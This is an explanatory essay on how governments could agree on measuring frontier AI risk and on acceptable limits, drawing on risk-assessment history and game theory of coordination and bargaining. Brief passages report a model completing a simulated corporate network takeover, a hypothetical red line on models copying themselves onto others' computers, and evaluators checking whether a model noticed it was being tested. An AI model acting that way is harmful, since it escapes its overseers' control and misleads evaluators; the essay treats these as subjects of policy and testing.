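# Agreeing on how to measure AI risk and agreeing on how much risk is acceptable

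## From a test score to a decision about AI risk

Governments and companies test advanced AI models to find out whether they could cause serious harm, either through malicious use or by acting in ways nobody intended. In a typical test, evaluators give a model a set of hacking exercises, or questions about handling a dangerous virus, and count how many it gets right. Deciding whether the model is too dangerous takes a further judgement, so two governments can agree on the count and still disagree about what to do next.

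Agreement on measurement covers what to test, how to run the test, what the terms mean and how to report the result. Government testing institutes already work on this together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"). Agreement on limits covers how much risk is acceptable and what a developer must do when a model exceeds that level.

Two imaginary countries, State A and State B, both host frontier developers (companies that build the most capable general-purpose models), and A's developers are ahead. Both governments test the same model on the same 100 hacking exercises and find that it solves 40. State A permits the release of models that score up to 50%, while State B's limit is 30%. The governments agree on the model's score, but the developer may release it only in State A.

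### The steps in between

Six steps lead from the test to the decision:

1. Choose what to measure. A and B choose skill at breaking into computers.
2. Run the test, under stated conditions.
3. Obtain a score, here 40%.
4. Estimate the risk: how much harm would follow, and with what probability, if people had access to a model that scores 40%?
5. Compare that estimate with the level of risk the government accepts.
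6. Act: allow release, demand more safeguards, or tell the developer to stop.

Agreement on measurement covers steps 1 to 3, and agreement on limits covers steps 5 and 6. The risk estimate in step 4 falls between them and is partly a technical product and partly a matter of judgement. A and B don't state this estimate, because they write their limits as test scores. But each government must have had some view of what a score of 30% or 50% would mean in the world, and used that view to set its limit.

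Engineers in older industries follow a similar sequence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) draws it from international standards: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Under those standards, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before anyone has a result. This seems wise, since a government that picks its limit after seeing the score can pick whichever limit gives the answer it wants. The standards use "evaluation" to mean comparing the result with the criteria, but AI researchers use it to mean the test itself. From here on, "evaluation" means a test that measures what an AI model or system can do or tends to do.

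### What a score leaves out

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete about a year earlier. It also completed a 32-step takeover of a simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. But the network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

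The score also depends on how much effort testers put into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance, for example with better prompts or tools, or by letting it work for longer. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, researchers varied how many tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) a model could use on each hacking task. With 2.5 million tokens, one recent model could reliably handle tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes. With 50 million, the same model could handle tasks of around 4 hours, roughly six times as long. If State A tested on a small token budget and State B on a large one, they could easily get different scores and each believe the other had made a mistake. A common method has to set the token budget or, as AISI prefers, report a curve of scores across budgets.

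Even a perfectly elicited score measures capability, not risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes model capabilities as sources of risk. A capable model leads to harm only when someone intentionally misuses it against a vulnerable target. A risk model sets out explicitly how a measured capability could lead to harm, how likely that harm is, and how severe it would be.

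Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models for cyberattacks. Each has four factors, and in its simplest form the calculation is a multiplication:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The team first estimated these factors assuming little or no AI assistance. Then it asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given benchmark score.

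As an invented example, suppose that without AI there are 200 criminal groups, each making 10 attempts a year, with a 1% chance of success and damage of 1 million dollars per success. Expected damage is 20 million dollars a year. One expert thinks that a model scoring 40% would draw in 50 more groups, double everyone's attempts to 20 and raise the success rate to 2%. Expected damage would then be 100 million dollars a year. A second expert expects no new groups, 12 attempts each and a success rate of 1.5%, which gives 36 million. Both experts accept the 40% score, but they disagree about how much the model would increase the number of criminal groups, their attempts and their success rate.

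Real experts disagree in a similar way. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity specialists to make estimates for one of their nine scenarios, discuss them, and then estimate again. The answers varied far more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities of success, and the spread widened as the benchmark tasks got harder. This is a problem because the hardest tasks matter most for a dangerous model. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet, but they argue that publishing numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree. This seems right, since the two invented experts above could at least look for evidence on how many attempts criminal groups make.

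There is also no standard way to build the risk model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on what the state of the art is. Teams that model the same scenario with different structures may find it hard even to compare their outputs.

The invented experts also differ on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with a chosen baseline. The first expert puts it at 80 million dollars a year compared with a world without AI, and the second puts it at 16 million. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. Using the previous model as the baseline can hide growth in total risk. If every new model adds 10% to the risk left by its predecessor,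 total risk more than doubles after eight releases, even though no single release looks alarming.

### Four ways to write a limit

A risk threshold states the limit directly, as a probability and severity of harm. Under US civil aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). An AI threshold might cap the increase in the probability that criminals use a model to cause a stated amount of economic damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies' safety frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, puts numbers on severity (more than 50 deaths, or over 1 billion dollars in damage), but according to Jackson and colleagues,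 it covers risks that could "plausibly" contribute to such an event, which leaves the probability open to interpretation.

A capability threshold is a level of model capability above which a developer must add safeguards. The 50% and 30% in the example are very simple capability thresholds, with "do not release" as the safeguard. Companies usually define their thresholds in words, not numbers. Anthropic's current policy has one for the production of "non-novel" chemical or biological weapons. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anthropic considers that threshold too loosely specified to judge with confidence whether a model has passed it.

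The term "capability threshold" has no universally accepted definition either. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that some practitioners mean a capability paired with adequate safeguards, while others mean the capability alone. Suppose a model scores 60% and its developer has installed excellent filters against misuse. Under the first definition, the model may not have crossed A's threshold, but under the second it has, and the filters are the response to the crossing. Two governments could therefore sign a text that uses the term and agree to different things.

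A red line is a capability or behaviour that a government treats as unacceptable whatever the safeguards. One example would be a ban on any model that can copy itself onto other people's computers without permission, even if the developer promises to keep it locked up. (This term, too, lacks a settled definition.)

Finally, a training-compute threshold is a limit expressed as the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). Training compute is easy to check but a poor guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

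For the rest, they advise first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then working backwards with a risk model to find the capability at which risk would exceed that level. They recommend using that capability threshold for everyday decisions because capabilities are easier to test than risks. In the example, this procedure shows that the gap between 50% and 30% could have quite different causes.

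- A and B might accept the same expected damage, say 50 million dollars a year of added harm, and believe different risk models. State A listens to the expert who says 16 million. State B listens to the one who says 80 million.
- They might share the 80 million estimate, with A willing to accept 100 million and B only 50 million.
- They might agree on all of this and differ in caution. The EU's code, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, requires a safety margin for things like incomplete elicitation. Perhaps both governments think the trouble starts at 50%, and B subtracts 20 points in case its testers missed something.

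Better evidence could in principle close the gap in the first case and would probably narrow it in the third. It would not help in the second case, because the gap there doesn't come from missing facts. An outsider who sees only the two limits cannot tell which case applies, and the two governments may not know either.

Agreeing on a limit also means agreeing on what must be done when a model crosses it. Companies' answers vary widely. In the 2025 frameworks that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares, Meta commits to not releasing a model at its "high" risk level and to stopping development at "critical". NVIDIA, at the highest of its five levels, requires a detailed risk assessment and approval from an independent committee. When Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024, most agreed that a company should disclose a breach publicly and inform key stakeholders,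 but they did not agree on what else it should do.

### Why no measurement settles what is acceptable

The distinction between measuring a risk and deciding what to do about it is much older than AI. Its standard statement is the US National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), often called the Red Book. Congress had requested the study after years of dispute over chemicals such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, partly to learn whether the scientists' analysis should be separated from the regulators' decisions. The Council defined risk assessment as using the facts to characterise the health effects of a hazard, and risk management as weighing policy options and choosing among them, which brings in engineering, economic, social and political concerns. In the chain above, risk assessment ends with step 4 and risk management begins with step 5.

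The reason for drawing a line there is that a risk estimate contains no instruction. British nuclear regulators, in an example that Koessler and colleagues cite, call a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Nothing happens to the reactor at 1 in 10,000. The regulators chose that figure, and a different society with the same reactor and the same data could choose another without making any scientific error. For AI, Koessler and colleagues identify three trade-offs that anyone who sets a level has to face: how to weigh harms against benefits, how far the cost of safeguards should count, and how to treat uncertainty about all of these. More testing can sharpen the quantities that go into the trade-offs. It cannot supply the weights. There is so far little common ground on them, and *Toward Risk Thresholds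 for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes the lack of widely agreed criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable as a persistent challenge. (Sixteen AI developers did pledge at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to set thresholds of their own.)

A serious objection to all this is that values affect the assessment too, as the Council itself pointed out. Toxicologists often had data on high doses of a chemical and needed to know the effect of low ones. Several mathematical curves might fit the data about equally well but give very different estimates at low doses. Somebody had to choose a curve, and choosing the cautious one is partly a policy decision. The Council called such choices "risk assessment policy" and blamed some of the controversy over regulation on people confusing them with the broader choices of risk management.

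AI testing involves many similar choices. A tester who gives the model 50 million tokens has in effect decided to guard against a patient, well-funded attacker. A modeller who counts damage in dollars leaves out harms that have no price. The choice of baseline for marginal risk determines whether past increases in risk still count. None of these choices is purely factual, so agreeing on how to measure risk always involves some agreement on values.

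The distinction between measuring risk and deciding how much is acceptable mostly survives in the form the National Research Council gave it. Its committee asked agencies to keep the two activities conceptually distinct, to write down which assumptions they had picked and why, and to follow uniform guidelines so that they didn't reopen the same arguments for every chemical. It did not recommend moving risk assessment into a separate organisation, which it thought would disrupt useful communication and add nothing to what scientists knew. Governments could follow this advice for AI by settling the token budget, the baseline and the unit of harm in advance, and saying openly that these are choices. The Council did not expect even considerable improvements in risk assessment to end controversy over regulation. If A and B agreed on all the choices about measurement and both arrived at 80 million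 dollars a year, they would still have to decide whether that was too much.

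## Coordination problems, collaboration problems and bargaining

Two governments can fail to agree for different reasons. They may only need to make the same choice, as drivers need to choose the same side of the road, but haven't managed it yet. Or each might gain by breaking whatever rule they chose. Game theory distinguishes these situations by listing each side's choices and giving each side a payoff for every result, a number for how much that side values it.

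Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, used this approach to ask why self-interested states with no government above them accept joint rules. They often don't need such rules, because each state gets its preferred result by acting alone. Stein argued that joint rules become worthwhile in two situations. In a coordination problem, the parties gain by making the same choice, and once they have, none gains by switching alone. In a collaboration problem, all the parties gain if they all show restraint, but each gains more by abandoning it while the others comply.

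Snidal (1985) developed the same contrast in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* and objected that scholars tended to treat every failure of cooperation as a collaboration problem, although coordination problems have very different properties.

State A and State B, the two imaginary countries with different release limits, can illustrate both. The payoffs below are invented. Each cell lists A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

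### Agreeing on a method

Suppose governments A and B are choosing between two token budgets for their hacking tests. Neither government prefers one budget to the other, but the results are useful to them only if comparable.

| | B uses 2.5 million tokens | B uses 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses 2.5 million tokens** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses 50 million tokens** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both use 50 million tokens and A switches alone, A's payoff falls from 3 to 0. The same is true for B, and for the smaller budget. Each matching pair of choices is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by switching alone. The only difficulty is choosing the same budget. If the governments chose at random, their choices would differ half the time, but one phone call would be enough for them to agree.

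Stein calls such an agreement self-enforcing because each party prefers to keep it even without monitoring or punishment. Some economists, including Telser, whom Stein cites, also apply the term to agreements that a party keeps only because it fears how the others would respond to a breach. In Stein's stricter sense, the breach itself must immediately leave the party worse off, as when A's results stop being comparable on the day A switches, whether or not B reacts.

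A convention of this kind doesn't have to be rigid. Stein (1990), in *Why Nations Cooperate*, gives the example of air traffic control. Pilots and controllers may speak any language they share, so a Mexican pilot landing in Madrid can speak Spanish, but every control centre must have enough English speakers on duty to direct pilots who don't know the local language.

Now suppose each government has already built its laboratories and trained its staff around its own method, so adopting the other's method would be expensive.

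| | B uses A's method | B uses B's method |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's method** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses B's method** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

This is still a coordination problem, because if both use A's method, B gets only 2 but would get 0 by switching alone. There is now also a distributional conflict, which is a disagreement over which of several mutually beneficial agreements to choose, because each favours a different party.

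That conflict can stop A and B from reaching either agreement. If they have to choose without talking, one equilibrium has each of them insisting on its own method two-thirds of the time. B then expects 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 from going along with A, and 4 × 1/3 = 4/3 from insisting, so it has no reason to change. The same is true of A. They end up with different methods five times in nine, and each averages 4/3, which is less than the 2 it would get if they both used the other's method.

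Stein compares this to two cars arriving at a crossroads. One rule lets Cadillacs go before Volkswagens, which Stein calls "coordination for the powerful". Another lets the car on the right go first, so each driver gets priority some of the time. A and B could copy the second rule by using A's method for hacking tests and B's for biology. If the two subjects matter equally, each government would average 3.

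B might still abandon a common method it dislikes, but it would have little reason to do so in secret, since it would be leaving to push A into switching. Stein therefore expects departures from coordination agreements to be public and to harm the state that departs. Because these departures are public, inspectors aren't needed to detect them.

All of this depends on the payoffs staying the same. For a long time, countries claimed unused radio frequencies more or less on a first-come, first-served basis, which they all preferred to interference. As the band filled up, some developing countries could not find a free frequency. According to Stein, they came to prefer a jammed frequency, where the other broadcaster might eventually give up, to not broadcasting at all, and they demanded planned allocation. Similarly, if the value B places on going its own way rose from 0 to 3, B would abandon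 A's method, and nothing in the old agreement would stop it.

### Agreeing on a limit

Next, suppose A and B have agreed not to allow the release of any model that scores above a certain level. Each government must then decide whether to comply.

| | B complies | B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A breaches** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B complies, A gets 3 by complying and 4 by breaching. If B breaches, A gets 0 by complying and 1 by breaching. Whatever B does, A does better by breaching, and the same is true for B. In this situation, known as the prisoners' dilemma, both breach and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both complied.

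Communication alone won't solve this problem, because joint compliance is not an equilibrium. Each government could sincerely promise to comply and still find later that it would gain by breaking the promise. Stein concludes that the parties have to define cheating, and that each must be confident of detecting the other's cheating immediately. This would explain why arms control treaties devote so much text to verification, and why the International Coffee Agreement, which divided up the coffee market, had an elaborate system for monitoring its members.

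According to *Interests, Power, Knowledge*, a review of this literature by Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1996), an international organisation that supports a coordination agreement may need to collect information about what its members intend to do, while one that supports a collaboration agreement has to find out what they have actually done.

Whether a limit on AI has these payoffs depends heavily on how much a country gains by breaching it alone. If a dangerous model mostly threatened the country that released it, breaching alone might be worth 2 to A instead of 4. A would then comply if it expected B to comply, and the same goes for B. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Stein thought that states in this position need only know each other's preferences. Hasenclever and colleagues report a more cautious view from the political scientists Michael Zürn and Lisa Martin. A state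 may wrongly suspect that the other would cheat, and when the stakes are high it may reasonably play safe and breach first. An agreement that improves communication could prevent that. Their caution seems right, since a government that complies alone still gets 0.

The payoffs could also be worse for cooperation than a prisoners' dilemma. One state may already be getting its favourite result and have no interest in a limit, so the other can persuade it only with threats or side payments. In Zürn's ranking, states are most likely to build joint rules in assurance problems, followed by coordination problems, collaboration problems, and finally cases where one state needs persuading.

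Some evidence suggests that the type of situation matters. Researchers in Tübingen studied 13 policy areas, most of them in East-West relations before 1989, and Hasenclever and colleagues report that the type of situation figured prominently in the results compared with rival explanations. But states eventually made joint rules in all 13 areas, so the sample is a poor guide to problems that states never solve.

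### When repeated play sustains restraint

Governments rarely face such a choice only once. Suppose A and B decide every year whether to comply, each sees every breach by the other, and a single breach ends the agreement for good, so that both get 1 in every later year. Let *w* be the weight that A gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. If *w* is 0.9, a payoff next year counts for 90% of the same payoff now. (A chance that the whole issue will have gone away by next year also lowers *w*.)

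Complying for ever is worth

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*)

Breaching now is worth

4 + *w* + *w*² + … = 4 + *w*/(1 − *w*)

Complying is at least as good when 3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 4 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Multiplying both sides by (1 − *w*) gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3*w*, and therefore

*w* ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3

The top of the fraction is what A gains this year by breaching, and the bottom is how far A's payoff drops once B stops complying too. If *w* is one half, complying is worth 6 and breaching 5, so A complies. If *w* is one fifth, complying is worth 3.75 and breaching 4.25, so A breaches.

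A threshold of one third is easy to meet, since most governments presumably care about next year at least that much. But the threshold rises with the payoff from a lone breach. If that payoff were 10 instead of 4, *w* would have to be at least (10 − 3)/(10 − 1), or about 78%. The calculation also assumes perfect detection and that B can still retaliate next year. If one breach put A permanently out of reach, B could not punish it later and the calculation would be wrong.

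Stein has similar doubts about repeated play in general. States can disappear, so Stein thinks they cannot treat the game as endless. The stakes are also typically so high that, without a formal agreement, fear of exploitation would drive states to breach anyway. Even patient governments may never start cooperating, because breaching every year remains an equilibrium for both however large *w* is. If B will breach regardless, A gains nothing by complying.

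### Which agreement, and who decides?

The table for the limit has only one cell in which both governments comply, so it doesn't show which limit they are complying with. A wanted 50% and B wanted 30%. Both might prefer any figure in that range to having no limit, but they would rank the figures in opposite orders.

Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, argued that the real contest is often of this kind. He studied broadcasting, the allocation of radio frequencies, telecommunications and remote sensing (observing the Earth from satellites). In Krasner's account, states in these areas disagreed about which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, an economics term for the set of outcomes where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. They were not stuck at an outcome that all of them could improve on. In the contested choice of method, A's method (4, 2)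 and B's method (2, 4) both lie on the frontier.

Krasner argues that the more powerful state wins such disagreements. States formed no joint rules for broadcasting and remote sensing, where power was very unequal and they did not share basic principles. They did create rules for radio frequencies and telecommunications, where no state could impose its own solution, and then changed them as the balance of power shifted. If A can manage quite well without a common method and B can't, A can wait until B gives in, so the relevant power may have little to do with armies.

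### Bargaining first, then enforcement

By the 1990s, scholars were arguing about whether coordination or collaboration problems were more common in world politics. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that this question misdescribes the problem states face, because nearly every agreement has a bargaining phase followed by an enforcement phase. The parties first have to bargain because there are nearly always many ways to write an agreement, and they disagree about which is best. Once they have settled on terms, they also have to monitor and enforce the agreement, because at least one of them usually has some temptation to cheat. Fearon allows for a few exceptions, such as air traffic guidelines, that may largely enforce themselves.

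Two-by-two tables also represent bargaining poorly. Real negotiators make offers or hold out over months and years, without knowing the least that the other side would accept. In *Theories of International Regimes*, Haggard and Simmons (1987) complained that such tables reduce a continuous range of choices to "cooperate" and "defect", and warned that analysts are tempted to pick payoffs that fit the outcome they already know. Both criticisms apply to A and B, whose limits could be set at any percentage and whose payoffs nobody has measured.

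In Fearon's model, two states choose between two possible deals, each preferring a different one. While they disagree, both go without the benefits of a deal. Once one gives way, they play a repeated prisoners' dilemma in which the chosen deal determines what each state gets if both comply.

The enforcement phase works much like the yearly game between A and B. Fearon also uses permanent punishment, for convenience, and adds a lag between a breach and the other side's response. A state keeps the deal when

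weight on payoffs after the lag ≥ (lone breach − deal)/(lone breach − both breach)

With the payoffs used above and a lag of one year, this gives one third again. The condition is easier to meet when the lag is shorter or when states care more about later payoffs, which the field calls a longer "shadow of the future". The condition also shows why lopsided deals between equals are fragile. Suppose the agreed limit is worth 3.5 a year to A and only 2.5 to B. A will comply if its weight on next year is at least one sixth, but B's weight has to be at least one half. B is therefore more likely to cheat because it got the worse deal.

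Fearon's less expected result concerns the bargaining phase. Take the payoffs for the contested method as yearly values: 4 from the better deal, 2 from the worse one and 0 from no deal. If A gives way today, it gets 2 every year from now on. If it holds out for another year, it loses this year's 2, but B might give way in the meantime, and then A would get 4 every year. Let *p* be the chance that B gives way during the year, and suppose that A will give way at the end of it if B hasn't. Holding out is worthwhile when

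*w* × [4*p* + 2(1 − *p*)]/(1 − *w*) ≥ 2/(1 − *w*)

which simplifies to *p* ≥ (1 − *w*)/*w*. If *w* is 0.6, A should hold out only if it thinks B has at least a two-thirds chance of giving way. If *w* is 0.9, a chance of 11% is enough, and if *w* is 0.99, a chance of about 1% will do. A patient government gains more from winning, because the better terms will last, and it loses less by waiting, because a deal next year is almost as good as a deal now. B can do the same arithmetic, so both stand firm.

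Fearon models this as a war of attrition, in which each side loses by holding out until one concedes. In the equilibria with delay, each state concedes at a steady average rate that leaves the other indifferent between conceding and waiting. With the payoffs here, Fearon's formula gives an average delay of 1/(2*r*) years, where *r* is the rate at which the states discount the future. The average delay is 5 years if *r* is 10% a year and 50 years if it is 1%. Patience makes an agreement easier to enforce, but it also gives both sides a reason to bargain harder over the terms. Fearon notes that Snidal had raised this possibility in 1985 but expected the stability of coordination to outweigh it in most cases.

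Even in the model, long delays are not inevitable, because in some equilibria one side gives way at once. Delays are also shorter when the difference between the two deals is small compared with the harm of going without one. In one of Fearon's examples, where that harm is very large by comparison and the discount rate is 10%, the states agree within a year about 63% of the time, even in the slowest equilibrium. States also settle faster when the benefits of a deal will be short-lived. A and B would probably agree on a two-year limit sooner than on a permanent one, though breaches would be harder to deter because each side would have less future benefit to lose.

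Fearon also works out a version in which each state knows how much it loses without a deal, somewhere between 1 and 2 units a year, but not how much the other loses. A state that loses 2 units a year gives way immediately. At a discount rate of 10%, a state that loses 1.1 is prepared to hold out for about 17 years. Holding out shows that a state loses little by waiting, and the state with the smaller loss gets the terms it wants. Fearon points out that this supports Krasner's view of power.

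### How far to trust the result

The weakest assumption is that only two deals are possible, since A and B could compromise on 40%. In standard models where the parties can make any offer and know each other's costs, they agree at once, however patient they are. When they don't know each other's costs, some equilibria have long delays and others have hardly any. Fearon accepts that bargaining theory gives no clear answer here. The holding-out result is best read as a possibility for patient states, not a forecast.

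Adding more countries can speed up a negotiation. A state that holds out in a large negotiation risks the others making a deal without it. When talks with Britain over the Single European Act stalled in the 1980s, France and Germany raised the prospect of forming their own free trade area. This risk acts like impatience, but it puts little pressure on a state that the others can't do without. State A, whose developers are ahead, may well be in that position.

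The historical evidence is suggestive. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, negotiators made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the US government's negotiating authority expired. Arms control went through both phases. During the 1950s the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections, and Fearon finds that the bargaining was not serious, especially on the American side. Reconnaissance satellites then made monitoring much easier. In the talks that led to the 1972 agreements on missiles and missile defences, the hardest questions were which missiles to count and how many each side could have.

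Fearon warns that studying past negotiations can make enforcement seem like a smaller obstacle than it is. States have little reason to negotiate seriously over terms they expect nobody to keep, so the negotiations historians can study are mostly ones where enforcement already looked manageable.

Holding out was also hard to recognise in the 1950s. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could conceivably get, which would have left nothing to bargain over. Fearon points instead to a 1955 memo by John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, who argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. The memo suggests a government waiting for better terms, but a government that wants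 no agreement may behave in exactly the same way for years. Fearon also admits that discount rates are very hard to measure across countries and issues. He offers only broad comparisons, so his work does not strongly test the central prediction about patience and delay.

### What is left of the two labels

Fearon's criticism doesn't undermine the logic of Stein's two games, but it means that each game describes part of an agreement rather than a whole one. Parties face a coordination problem with a distributional conflict when they choose the terms, and then a collaboration problem in keeping to them if any party would gain by cheating.

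Agreements on measurement and agreements on limits differ in how much bargaining and enforcement they require. If governments A and B adopt A's hacking test, they may have argued for a long time about whose test to use, but B then has little reason to cheat, as long as it wants comparable results. If they adopt a release limit of 40%, they have to bargain over the number, and each government will then be tempted to break the limit whenever one of its developers has a profitable model that scores 45%. The measurement agreement could still take longer to reach, because governments that expect to use a testing standard for decades have reason to hold out for the one they prefer, even if neither would ever want to break it.

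## Is agreement on measurement methods pure coordination?

A and B settled on a token budget in one phone call when neither preferred any particular budget. The real talks about testing methods involve the ten members of the Network: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, although Chinese companies also build advanced models. The group began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025, when it shifted its focus to the science of testing.

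### What the Network has agreed

In February 2026 the members published eight points of consensus, set out in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed that evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they run it and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. Evaluators should also report each evaluation separately, check the quality of their results and state their uncertainty, consider different languages and cultures, and write headline findings that non-specialists can follow. The members agreed only that elicitation should suit the evaluation's purpose. Some evaluators want to measure a model's best performance, and others want to measure its performance in ordinary use.

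Few governments would object to any of this. The members also listed five questions they had not settled, and these look harder: whether evaluations should use risk models, what evaluators should put first when money and time are short, what information they should share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system, meaning a model together with the filters, tools and other software around it.

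By the time its members met in Seoul in July 2026, the Network had completed a first guidance document, *Best Practice*. It covers automated evaluations, in which software (often another language model) grades the answers. The Network wrote it for third-party evaluators who use existing tests.

An evaluator who follows the guidance starts by defining exactly which capability to measure and checking that the chosen test measures it. To keep results comparable, the evaluator should apply the same scoring rules to every model but may vary the prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look weaker than it is. For elicitation, the evaluator splits the questions into separate sets. As a starting point, the Network suggests 2 to 5 questions for early experiments, 70–80% of the questions for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final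 score. Otherwise, the evaluator may settle on prompts that work well only on the questions used for tuning. When running and debugging the test, the evaluator keeps full logs, starts with small runs, and reads transcripts for signs that the model looked up the answers or noticed that it was taking a test.

The guidance does not cover how to interpret results. An evaluator who follows every step and reports a score of 40% gets no advice on whether 40% is alarming. The Network left out tests of safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something compared with, say, an internet search. It also excluded agentic tests, in which a model uses tools to carry out long tasks, though it thinks many of the same practices apply to them. AISI's 32-step takeover of a simulated corporate network is one such test.

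Much of the guidance asks evaluators to disclose their choices rather than telling them what to choose. They may turn a model's safeguards on or off, and let it reason for a short or a long time, as long as they report and justify what they did. Two governments could follow the guidance, get results of 25% and 45% from the same model, and see why the results differed. This is useful, but it doesn't give them a common method.

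### The argument that nothing is at stake

The case for calling this pure coordination rests on three premises:

1. Changing method is cheap.
2. Once others have converged on a method, no government gains by using a different one.
3. Using a method obliges nobody to act on the result.

If all three hold, governments are in the position of A and B with their two equally good token budgets.

### Is changing method cheap?

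Agreement on measurement methods is usually pure coordination, at least while the methods are new, because an evaluator can quickly rewrite a prompt or adopt a different report template. The Network's guidance also avoids making anyone give up their own software. It recommends an established testing package and names both Inspect, from AISI, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation.

*All or Nothing* (Urpelainen, 2009) argues that national rules become harder to change as they age, so governments do best to harmonise them early. Its main evidence comes from chemical safety. The United States passed a law on testing new chemicals in 1976, the European Community then agreed on its own law, and the two sides negotiated from 1977 at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

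One question was whether each country would accept safety data from foreign laboratories that followed common test guidelines and common standards of laboratory practice. Only the United States already had such guidelines, so the Europeans had none of their own to replace. They accepted guidelines compatible with the American ones, and the agreement lasted. The other question was which tests a company had to carry out before introducing a new chemical. European law required a fixed set of tests before a company marketed a chemical. American law required data before manufacture and let regulators decide case by case what they needed. Negotiators found a compromise in 1980, but the Reagan administration refused to endorse it the following year.

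The Network's position resembles the first of these negotiations. Its guidance builds most notably on draft guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) represents the United States. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the agency notes that the consensus reflects many of CAISI's own efforts. The other members apparently had little to give up by starting from an American draft. (The chemicals case is only one case, and the two negotiations differed in more than the age of the rules. The two sides also cared much less about whose laboratory guidelines they used than about which tests to require. Urpelainen's interviews suggest that both differences mattered, and he presents the case as a check on whether his theory is plausible, not as a test of it.)

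A weakness of the premise is that some methods are cheap to adopt but expensive to keep using. A government that moves from 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million pays for up to twenty times as many tokens in every later test. The Network has not settled whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's institute recommends starting with lightweight tests and going deeper only if they find something. A rich institute can easily afford to insist on the expensive method, but a small one would have to find the money or rely on other people's results.

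### Can anyone gain by being different?

A government that uses the common method can compare its results with everyone else's, and its companies may be able to test once instead of several times. The OECD estimates the direct savings from accepting foreign chemical data at 60 million dollars a year. A government seems to have little to gain from writing its own definitions, log formats and report templates.

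However, a government might gain from a low score, and a tester can produce one by following the agreed procedure but trying fewer prompts. Stein had public departures from the common method in mind, but this one is hard to see from outside, because a half-hearted search for a model's best performance looks much like a thorough search on a weak model. The Network asks evaluators to record which settings they tried and which they discarded, which should make a half-hearted search harder to hide.

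The OECD had a similar worry and set up a programme to check that laboratories complied. Officials told Urpelainen that the need for joint inspections had faded, and that ignorance of the rules had been a bigger problem than deliberate cheating. But governments sometimes abandon a common method to save money. When the European Union overhauled its chemicals law in the 2000s, it exempted one category of tests from the agreed laboratory standards. An American official said this "shocked" US regulators.

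### Does a result commit anyone to act?

The Network's guidance attaches no legal consequences to test results, but its members have their own laws and use test results in applying them. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* describes it as a way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties by evaluating a model and, if necessary, restricting its availability. Researchers at the JRC, the Commission's science service, have proposed using test results to decide which models should face more rigorous and costly evaluation.

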